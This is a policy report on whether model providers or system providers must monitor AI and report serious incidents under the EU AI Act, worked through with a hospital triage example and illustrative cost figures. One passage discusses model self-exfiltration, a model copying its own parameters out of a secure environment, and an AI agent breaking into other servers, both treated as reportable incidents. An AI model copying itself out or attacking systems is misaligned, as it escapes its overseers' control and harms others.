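# Who should monitor AI and report incidents: the model provider or the system provider

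## The model, the system and the two claims at issue

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which entered into force in August 2024, regulates the safety of AI products. Among other things, it requires certain companies to monitor their products after release and report serious incidents to the authorities. Often, one company trains a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, and another company builds and sells a product based on that model. If the product harms someone, the fault may lie in either company's work or in how the model and the rest of the product fit together.

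Lawmakers gave the duties to monitor AI and report incidents to companies that supply products for the most sensitive uses and to companies that make the most capable models. They gave almost none of these duties to companies that make other general-purpose models. That choice might be justified because it spares companies some regulatory burden, and because the company that built the product may be better placed to tell whether the model or something around it caused the harm.

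### Where a model ends and a system begins

Recital 97 of the Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system (recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law). In the text published by the Council of the EU, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become a system itself. Other companies can get the model as a download, as a software library, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The European Commission applies the same test to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent usually has an interface of some kind, so it counts as a system, and it will typically contain a general-purpose model.

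The line between model and system is less clear than recital 97 suggests. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, has entries for "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but none for "AI model" alone. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of systems and related terms but only 43 of models. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure those numbers fit into), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. On that definition, the standing instructions a company writes to steer somebody else's model are part of the system.

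The line between model and system can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the behaviour. In this report, attribution means finding out whether an incident came from the model, the rest of the system, or the two together.

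### Three roles and one death

The Act uses "provider" for anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Two companies can fit that description in a single product, so this report distinguishes between them. The model provider develops the general-purpose model and places it on the market. The system provider builds a usable product around a model and supplies it under its own name. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) calls this company the integrator, and the Act calls it the "downstream provider". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital or an employer.

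This report uses one example throughout. Company M makes a general-purpose model and sells access to it through an API. Company S builds a triage assistant for hospitals on that model, and a hospital buys it. A nurse types in a new patient's symptoms, Company S's software adds its own instructions and some of the patient's record, the model returns an assessment, and the software turns the assessment into an urgency level on the nurse's screen. The assistant gives one patient too low an urgency level, and the patient dies after waiting. The model may have misjudged a clear description of the symptoms. Company S's software may have cut off the part of the record that mattered. The two companies' work may have been sound separately but failed in combination. The hospital may also have used the assistant for patients it was never meant for.

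Real companies sometimes hold both roles. OpenAI provides both the GPT models and ChatGPT, the chatbot that runs on them, while Microsoft's Copilot is a system that uses OpenAI's model. Under recital 97, a company that provides both the model and the system has the duties of both roles. A system provider can also become a model provider by retraining the model it bought. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold for this at one third of the computation used to train the original model. Company S would stay well below that threshold if it lightly retrained the model on old triage records.

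### Why there are two sets of duties

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered systems only. Its definition, which Digital Policy Alert's *Title I* reproduces, described an AI system as software that uses listed techniques to generate outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The proposal treated risk as dependent on use, since software that sorts patients can be harmful even though similar software that sorts holiday photos may be harmless. It therefore singled out high-risk systems, which are AI systems whose intended use falls in a category that the Act regulates most strictly, such as medical triage or hiring. The company that chose the use and sold the system carried most of the responsibility.

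OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while the proposal was still under negotiation. Meyers and colleagues explain that it upset the assumptions that a system has one particular purpose and that the same company makes both the model and the system. Lawmakers could still have left all the obligations with system providers, because a model does nothing until someone builds it into a system. They decided against this partly because they did not want each side to blame the other. Prospective system providers argued that they could not answer for risks that came from the model, and model providers replied that they could not answer for risks that only became real inside another company's product. Lawmakers also came to think that some risks arose from the models themselves, however they were used, and they worried that a model with many uses would face conflicting rules.

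So they added a second set of duties, for models. The negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) examines whether the result departs from the original risk-based design. In one respect it plainly does, since the strictest model duties depend on what a model can do, regardless of its intended use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* justifies the model duties on the grounds that these models form the basis for a range of downstream systems.

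The model duties come in two tiers. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The top tier is for systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could therefore cause harm at scale across the many products that use them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. Some have criticised this measure, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Only providers in the top tier have model-level duties to monitor and to report incidents. We can call this rule the systemic-risk cut-off.

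Post-market monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence of how a product behaves after release, to see whether it needs correction. A serious incident, under Article 3(49), is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The patient's death in the triage example qualifies if the low rating contributed to it. Both definitions come from an older approach that considered only systems, and the Act's wording still refers only to AI systems in each. However, Recitals 114 and 115 extend both ideas to providers of systemic-risk models.

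### The two claims

The two reasons for the cut-off come from a paper by Meyers and colleagues for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels. They observe that providers of models below the cut-off have no duty to monitor after release or to report serious incidents. They suggest that this omission "may reflect an intention" not to make such providers monitor their customers' systems. Their first claim is that this would reduce the overall regulatory burden. Their second is that it would leave responsibility with the parties that have better information about whether an incident relates to the model or to the system.

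All of this is conjecture about what legislators had in mind, and the three authors cite no document for it. They also word it in three different ways. In the executive summary they write that the favoured parties have better access to information in general, in the body of the paper they limit this to information about attribution, and a page later they mention only the burden. The first two versions differ widely. Company S and the hospital will almost certainly hear of the patient's death before Company M does, but that doesn't mean they can tell whether the model or Company S's own instructions produced the low rating, as the second claim requires.

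The authors call the lack of duties below the cut-off surprising and object that a model below it can play a part in people's deaths without its provider having any duty to report or to collaborate. A system provider has no duty under the Act to tell the model provider about a serious incident, and a model provider that learns of a flaw has no specific duty to warn the other companies that build on the same model. The authors would prefer every company in the chain to have a duty to share the information the others need.

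The project's supporters included Amazon, Microsoft, TCS and the Belgian regulator IBPT. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content and that the views are the authors' own. The supporters' interests are also mixed. Microsoft, for example, sells Copilot, which is built on another company's model, so it would benefit from a rule that made model providers share more, but the same rule would burden it wherever it supplies the model itself.

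The legislators make neither claim about their motive in recitals 97 to 133, which explain the Act's rules on models. Recital 109 comes closest to the first. It says that the duties on model providers should be proportionate to the type of provider, and that small companies should have simplified ways to comply which "should not represent an excessive cost". But this concerns how providers should fulfil the duties they have, and it depends on the size of the company, so it gives no reason to spare a large company whose model falls below the cut-off. The recitals justify the top tier's extra duties on the ground that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach.

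The recitals offer even less evidence for the second claim, and that evidence is mixed. Recital 111 says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market or once deployers interact with it, which gives some support to the idea that knowledge is gained downstream. In Recital 101, however, the legislators treat system providers as companies that need a good understanding of the model and depend on the model provider's documentation to get it. Because the legislators left no stated motive on record, the two claims are best read as arguments that someone could make for the cut-off, and should be judged on whether they are true.

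### Which duties apply now

The two sets of duties apply from different dates. The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, on the schedule reported in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

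Most duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use is listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems tied to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Emergency patient triage is on the Annex III list, so the first date matters for Company S. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that keeping the old date risked significantly higher costs. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were available, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and the Parliament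 both insisted on fixed dates.

The new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but the duties at issue, post-market monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems, are elsewhere in the Act, in Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a policy tracker, therefore treats these articles as in force since 2 August 2026 for providers of many Annex I systems, and the same reasoning would seem to apply to Annex III systems. That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the delayed sections. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. The Commission's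 guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027.

Suppose the patient dies in December 2026. If Company M's model is above the cut-off and caused the death, Company M already has a duty to report it, and the Commission can enforce that duty. Company S, which has better information according to the second claim, probably has no such duty yet under the high-risk rules. If its assistant is already on sale, is supplied only to private hospitals and never changes much in design, Company S may not acquire one in December 2027 either.

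## Who must monitor and report under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets up two routes for reporting an incident. In the first, the hospital informs Company S, which reports to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for high-risk systems. In the second, Company M reports to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, but only if its model is above the systemic-risk cut-off. Neither company has to find out whether the model or the rest of the system was at fault before it reports. A company can therefore report incidents well without being good at attribution, which weakens one of the two arguments for the cut-off.

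To see how the duties will work once the high-risk rules apply in full, suppose that Company S launches its triage assistant in 2028 and the patient dies that year.

### Monitoring a high-risk system

Article 72 requires Company S to set up and document a post-market monitoring system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording. Company S must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data about the assistant's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and robustness. The data can come from hospitals or other sources, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

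Where relevant, Company S must also analyse how the assistant interacts with other AI systems. Article 72 has no matching requirement for the model inside the assistant, so Company S might comply by tracking the urgency levels that reach the nurse, without separately keeping the model's raw answers. It would need those answers later to tell whether the model gave a bad answer or a good answer was handled badly.

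Company S describes its approach in a monitoring plan, which is part of its technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to set a template for this plan, listing its required elements, by February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the change was meant to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations. One drawback is that two companies building on Company M's model may record different things, which would make it harder to spot a fault that their products share.

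### From the hospital to the regulator

The hospital will probably learn of the death first. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If Company S does not answer within 24 hours, the hospital takes over Company S's duties, including the report, but nobody has to tell Company M.

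This guidance is still a draft. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out on 26 September. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives 7 November 2025 as the deadline for comments, and the law firm expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published after the Omnibus became law, reports that the Commission had still not issued a final version, and it does not seem to have done so since. Some passages of the draft are blank, including the example for the rule on medical devices. The Commission could still change any of the points below.

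Company S reports to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under Article 73, it must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. Because the patient died, a suspicion of a causal link is enough and the limit falls to 10 days. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. Company S can send an incomplete report first if it needs more time.

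It is not quite clear when the reporting period starts. Under Article 73, it starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. One passage in the Commission's draft refers to when the "provider/deployer" becomes aware, while another mentions only the provider. If the period can start when the hospital becomes aware, a hospital that waits a week before calling Company S will have used up most of Company S's time to report.

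Under the Commission's proposed test, an incident or malfunction caused a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in that form without it. Indirect causes count too. One of the Commission's examples, which is almost identical to the triage case, is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

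This test links the harm to the AI system as a whole. If the assistant's low rating delayed treatment and the patient died as a result, Company S has to report, whether the model misjudged the symptoms or Company S's software cut off the record. Company S may first have to rule out a mistake by the hospital, because the Commission would exclude harm that results from wrong and unexpected use. It does not have to establish which part of the system failed before it reports.

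Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that each incident has one simple cause. The article is mainly about interacting AI systems, where several events can add up to a serious harm. The problem is smaller within a single product, because the model and the software around it count as one system regardless of how they combined to cause the harm. The problem would be harder to avoid if the hospital fed the assistant's rating into another company's bed-allocation system and the two systems together caused the delay.

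The report comes before any finding on whether the model or the rest of the system caused the incident. Article 73(6) then requires Company S to investigate the incident and the system without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authority, which in the Commission's draft means responding within 24 hours. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

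Until Company S has informed the authority, its investigation must also not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In its draft, the Commission tells providers to consider software updates, configuration changes, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. Company S could break this rule by rewriting its instructions to the model the morning after the death, even if the new instructions are safer.

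The rule in Article 73 binds only the provider of the high-risk system, so it does not stop Company M from updating or withdrawing the model behind its API in the meantime. If Company M does so, Company S may be unable to reproduce the answer that led to the low rating.

A market surveillance authority can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3) if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant. Article 75(3) makes no exception for models below the cut-off. The legislators evidently foresaw that a lack of information about the model could stall an investigation of the system, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the system provider's side already has the better information about causes.

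### Where other laws take over

Article 73 requires less reporting where certain other EU laws already require reports. For Company S, the most important exception concerns medical devices. If a high-risk system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations (European Commission, *Article 73*, paragraph 10). Software that rates how urgently a patient needs treatment may well be a medical device. If so, Company S's duty to report the death would come from medical-device law. That law's broad definition of an incident includes inadequate information from the manufacturer and user error caused by a device's ergonomic features.

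Company M's duty would not change, because the exception limits only Article 73. One death could then lead to two reports, one to a medical-device regulator and one to the AI Office, under laws with different definitions.

Article 73(9) makes a similar exception for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties. The Commission's draft applies this exception to the whole water, gas, electricity and road-traffic sectors, because operators there already report disruptions under EU laws on cybersecurity and critical services. Providers of AI systems used in these sectors would have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, such as when a system manages power shortages by systematically cutting off low-income areas. Even these reports might be rare, because the Commission would require them only for breaches that interfere significantly with people's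 rights on a large scale.

The Commission's reading seems too broad. The exception depends on whether the AI provider itself has an equivalent duty, and a company that sells software to a power station may not have one. The reading would also exempt many of the systems most likely to disrupt infrastructure, which would leave little use for the two-day limit on reporting those disruptions.

### The general duty for all AI systems

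The duties in Articles 26(5), 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk AI systems. That leaves other systems under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, which national authorities use to check products on sale and remove dangerous ones. Article 74(1) of the AI Act applies that law to every AI system within the Act's scope by treating the system as a product and its providers and deployers as economic operators.

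Regulation 2019/1020 requires a company with reason to believe that its product presents a risk to inform the authorities and cooperate in removing the risk. It sets no fixed deadline in days and no accompanying duty to monitor. The duty to inform depends on the company's view of the product, whereas Article 73 applies when a particular kind of event has happened. If Company S decided that a death was a freak occurrence, it could conclude in good faith that its product presented no continuing risk and that it had nothing to report.

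This duty may also not cover all AI systems. In 2019, before the AI Act existed, legislators attached it to a list of product laws. Its scope therefore depends on how far Article 74(1) extends that list, and a court could read that article narrowly.

Company M has no such duty, because it sells only a model and Article 74(1) extends the word "product" only to systems. The AI Act also exempts free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules.

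### What a systemic-risk model provider must do

The Act has no equivalent of Article 72 for models. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate the systemic risks their models may pose. Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, adds monitoring after release. Company S has to check whether its assistant still works well enough for hospitals, while Company M has to look for risks large enough to count as systemic. A tendency to underrate one kind of chest pain may never count as a systemic risk.

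The duty to report, by contrast, is in the Act itself. Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office without undue delay and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days or list what a report should contain. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, explains that Commitment 9 of the Code does both.

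In its initial report, Company M would give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, which model was involved and the available evidence for this. It would also describe its response and recommend what the authorities should do. The full report would add a root-cause analysis and any related patterns from Company M's monitoring, such as near misses. Company M has to provide this information only to the best of its knowledge, but it must note what is missing.

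In the root-cause analysis, which amounts to attribution, Company M has to describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of its safeguards. In the triage case, the inputs would include Company S's instructions and the part of the patient's record that its software passed on. The Code evidently assumes that model providers can contribute something useful about causes.

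The time limits mostly match those for high-risk systems:

| Type of incident | Provider of a high-risk system (Article 73) | Provider of a systemic-risk model (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
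| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code is stricter about follow-up. Company M must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It can group similar incidents if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. It must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. According to act legal, this is because relevant information is often scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident.

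Model providers also have firmer guidance on how to report. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission published a reporting template for them on 4 November 2025. The template for high-risk systems came out with the draft guidance and is apparently still a draft.

### A definition written for systems

Both sets of reporting duties rely on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which refers only to AI systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an October 2026 LawAI analysis by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, examines the problems this causes.

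The definition causes few problems in the triage case. The assistant is a system, death is a listed harm, and Company M's model was involved. The definition doesn't specify how closely a model must be involved before its provider has to report, but Measure 9.3 of the Code requires a report if the model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to the harm. Read literally, this would include a case in which Company S's software cut off part of the record and the model correctly assessed the rest, since the model's answer was still part of the chain of events.

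The definition works less well when a model causes damage without injuring anyone. Suppose thieves copy Company M's model, or an agent running on the model breaks into another company's servers, but critical infrastructure keeps working. Serious harm to property may be the only category left, and LawAI points out that property seems to mean physical objects here. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems supports that reading, since its criteria for harm to property include the cost of repair and whether the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price.

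In paragraph 103 of its guidelines for model providers, the Commission also treats serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. Its two examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model parameters, which means copying them out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that this wording covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because "self-exfiltration" implies that a model can copy itself out.

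Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds companies or courts. In the Omnibus recitals, the legislators confirm that codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company complies with the Act. The Commission's reading still matters because the Commission alone enforces the model rules and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

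If a provider failed to report the theft of its model and challenged the resulting fine, the court would have to decide whether the purpose of the duty could outweigh a definition that doesn't clearly cover the theft. LawAI believes it should, because EU courts consider a provision's objectives and context as well as its wording. I find that plausible, but the provider would have a good counterargument, because the legislators left the definition unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026, a year after the Commission published its reading.

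Even if the Commission's reading prevailed, it would still be unclear whether providers must report near misses, or incidents that involve only models they have never placed on the EU market.

### When one company provides both the model and the system

The Digital Omnibus changed who receives some of the reports. Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems based on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those related to products under the Annex I safety laws, systems for critical infrastructure, and certain systems in law enforcement, border management, justice and finance. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

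Article 75(1a) requires providers of the high-risk systems in this group to report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of the national authority. The time limits and investigation rules in Article 73 still apply. If Company M sold its own triage assistant, it would report the death to the AI Office as a system provider. If its model were above the cut-off, the company would also report as a model provider.

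Under the change, the AI Office must pass the information on to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which seems odd because an ordinary report goes to the country where the incident occurred. If Company M's representative is in Dublin and the patient died in Lisbon, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) doesn't require it to inform the Portuguese one.

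The arrangement should make attribution easier, because one regulator supervises both the model and the system. The AI Office can order the company to explain how its system works and to keep data and documents. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office can also recover its costs if it finds that a company has broken the rules.

If Company S provides the system and Company M provides the model, Company S reports to the national authority and Company M reports to the AI Office. Both reports should still reach the Commission, because national authorities must immediately notify it of every serious incident and the AI Office is part of it. If Company M's model is below the cut-off, however, the Commission receives only the report that began with Company S.

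### When Articles 72 and 73 take effect

The Omnibus did not delay Articles 72 and 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. But it did delay the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with Article 26(5), the hospital's duty to give notice. So until December 2027, Articles 72 and 73 are probably in force but have no Annex III systems to apply to. The same is true of Article 75(1a), which also covers only high-risk systems. The general duty through Article 74(1) applies now because it doesn't depend on whether a system is high-risk.

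The exemption for systems already on the market could prolong this situation. According to the European Union's recitals, it covers a whole type and model of system. If Company S sold one copy of its assistant before December 2027, it could keep selling the same assistant to new hospitals without taking on the high-risk duties, as long as the design did not change significantly. The recitals do not specify whether replacing the AI model inside the assistant would count as a significant change. The answer could determine how long the exemption lasts for a product whose AI model is regularly replaced by the model's provider.

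### Four combinations

Emergency triage is on the high-risk list. For comparison, suppose that Company S also sells an assistant that summarises patients' notes and falls outside the high-risk categories. A summary leaves out an allergy, so a doctor prescribes the wrong drug and the patient dies. The table shows who would have to report a death caused by either product if Company S launched it in 2028, assuming that neither product is a medical device and that Company M is a separate company that follows the Code.

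| Combination | Hospital | Company S | Company M |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system (triage), systemic-risk model | Informs Company S immediately, then the market surveillance authority; within 24 hours under the draft guidance | Reports to the market surveillance authority as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days | Reports to the AI Office without undue delay, and within 10 days under the Code |
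| High-risk system (triage), model below the cut-off | Same as above | Same as above | No duty to report |
| Other system (note summaries), systemic-risk model | No duty under Article 26(5) | Informs the market surveillance authority if it has reason to believe that the product presents a risk; no fixed limit | Reports to the AI Office without undue delay, and within 10 days under the Code |
| Other system (note summaries), model below the cut-off | No duty under Article 26(5) | Informs the market surveillance authority if it has reason to believe that the product presents a risk; no fixed limit | No duty to report |

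When a high-risk system uses a model below the cut-off, Company S has to investigate alone. Company S may have the model documentation that Article 53(1)(b) requires Company M to provide, but Company M has no specific duty to help explain the incident.

The Act does the opposite when a systemic-risk model is inside a system that isn't high-risk. Company M is then the only company with a deadline, although it is the furthest from the patient and may never hear of the death. This makes more sense if the legislators were concerned mainly with how powerful the model is than if they wanted to leave responsibility with whoever has the best information about an incident.

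When the system isn't high-risk and the model is below the cut-off, only the general product-safety duty remains. Company S has to inform the authority if it believes its note-summarising assistant presents a risk, and nobody else has to report anything. If other companies use the same model to summarise medical notes, it may leave out allergies in their products too. Each company could treat its own case as a one-off, and Company M would have no duty to look for a pattern.

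## What limiting model-level duties to systemic-risk models saves and costs

If Company M's model falls below the systemic-risk cut-off, Company M saves the cost of monitoring and reporting. However, Company S still has to investigate the patient's death, and will probably spend more on the investigation if Company M doesn't help. The first claim for the cut-off, in Meyers and colleagues' summary, is that it reduces the "overall regulatory burden", so any extra cost to Company S has to be subtracted from Company M's saving.

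### Where the costs fall

A model provider pays for a monitoring system every year, even when there are no incidents, so the total yearly cost is the cost of one system multiplied by the number of providers that need one. Much of the money would go on staff. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that automated monitors can produce large numbers of alerts, which people then have to check.

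The total cost of reporting is the cost of one report multiplied by the number of reports, which depends on how often things go wrong. The regulator also has to pay people to read the reports, and the system provider pays for investigations.

The cut-off lowers spending on monitoring and on writing and reading reports, but raises spending on investigations. It lowers total spending only if the savings exceed the extra spending on investigations, and the savings depend on what model providers would do anyway. If Company M already checks its customers' use of its model for abuse, a legal duty to monitor would add less than the full cost of a monitoring system.

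### An example with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose the EU extended the monitoring and reporting duties to 100 more model providers, and that complying cost each of them €200,000 a year, or €20 million a year in total. Suppose also that these providers would then help with investigations at no further cost, saving a system provider €10,000 per investigation. The extension would pay for itself only if there were at least 2,000 such investigations a year.

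That is 20 investigations a year for each model provider, and this ratio doesn't depend on how many providers there are. With 10 providers, the duty would cost €2 million and break even at 200 investigations. In general, a standing duty breaks even when

investigations per provider = yearly cost per provider ÷ saving per investigation.

Nobody yet knows whether 20 is realistic, because the high-risk rules that will lead to many of these investigations don't apply yet.

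Now suppose the new duty is only to answer requests from system providers investigating a serious incident, and each answer costs the model provider €5,000. Each answer saves €10,000, so the duty saves more than it costs from the first request. A provider whose model is never involved in an incident pays nothing.

This result depends on the answers being useful. If only some answers save €10,000, the duty saves more than it costs only if more than half of them do. Company S might also ask too often, since asking would cost it little. Limiting the duty to serious incidents would reduce unnecessary requests, as would requiring Company S to explain why it suspects the model.

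A company can only answer questions about what it has recorded. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which draws lessons for AI from nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation and pharmaceuticals, cites research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear these will be used against them in court. A duty to answer requests might therefore need to include a duty to keep basic records, such as which version of the model was running on which date. If those records cost each provider €20,000 a year, the 100 providers would pay €2 million a year in total, and the combined duty would break even at 400 investigations.

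The table shows the yearly net saving under each version of the duty. A minus sign means the duty costs more than it saves.

| Investigations a year | Standing duty to monitor and report | Duty to answer requests | Duty to answer requests and keep basic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −€19 million | €0.5 million | −€1.5 million |
| 400 | −€16 million | €2 million | €0 |
| 2,000 | €0 | €10 million | €8 million |
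| 5,000 | €30 million | €25 million | €23 million |

Above 4,000 investigations a year, the standing duty costs less overall than the duty to answer requests, because its cost doesn't rise with each investigation. Below that number, answering requests is cheaper. The form of the duty therefore matters as well as the cut-off. A provider can reasonably be spared the cost of permanent monitoring and still have some duty to help.

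The Act already has something similar for high-risk systems. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 25(4) will require a company that supplies a component, such as a model, to agree in writing with the system provider what information, technical access and other assistance it will give. The details are left to negotiation, and Company S may have little bargaining power if Company M is much larger. The article also doesn't cover products outside the high-risk categories, such as the note-summarising assistant.

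The example does not count any harm that monitoring prevents. If Company M noticed that its model tended to leave out allergies and warned its customers, it might save lives. Every €1 million of harm prevented would lower the break-even point for the standing duty by 100 investigations. Some evidence from other fields suggests that reporting duties prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study that found consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where US law required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general, possibly because the requirement deterred unsafe practices. It is hard to know whether AI reporting would have a similar effect, and Wei and Heim did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis of it.

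### What the official estimates cover

No official estimate seems to isolate the cost of monitoring and incident reporting by model providers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus proposals, states that there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" under the existing Act, because most of it did not yet apply.

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected no more than 5–15% of AI applications to be high-risk. It put the theoretical maximum cost at about €10,000 for a company that provided a high-risk system and followed standard business procedures. Some of these companies would also pay €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These cost figures can't include the model-level duties, because the 2021 proposal covered only systems.

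The 2021 estimates also left out duties that lawmakers added later, including one requiring providers and deployers to make sure their staff knew enough about AI. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had volunteered to comply with parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. More than half of those who answered the question said uncertainty about this duty had led to extra costs, and about one in six put these at up to €50,000 a year. The sample was small and the companies had an interest in the outcome. Still, this one vague duty may have cost some of them more than the Commission had once expected all the high-risk rules to cost.

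In the same survey, 75% of respondents named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance as a challenge. Uncertainty about what to report may also add to the burden of incident reporting. If so, the Commission could reduce that burden by publishing clearer rules, without exempting anyone from reporting.

The savings estimates are even less useful. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the original version of the Omnibus, projected savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million, but none of the main changes it listed concerned a model provider's duty to monitor or report incidents. The Commission carried out no new impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the savings estimates for the whole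 Omnibus package as "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

The proposal does give one figure for the regulator's side. The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could move from elsewhere in the Commission. Their new tasks would be supervising certain AI systems and running a test environment for companies, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of reading reports from more model providers.

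The number of systemic-risk providers is also uncertain. A provider must notify the Commission when its model exceeds 10^25 operations, but outsiders counting such models must rely partly on estimates because developers are often reluctant to share technical details. Meyers and colleagues expect the number of these providers to remain manageable for the AI Office but don't give a figure. An exact count would help show what the present duties cost, but calculating what the cut-off saves would require knowing how many companies provide general-purpose models below it.

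### What crash reports cost in the United States

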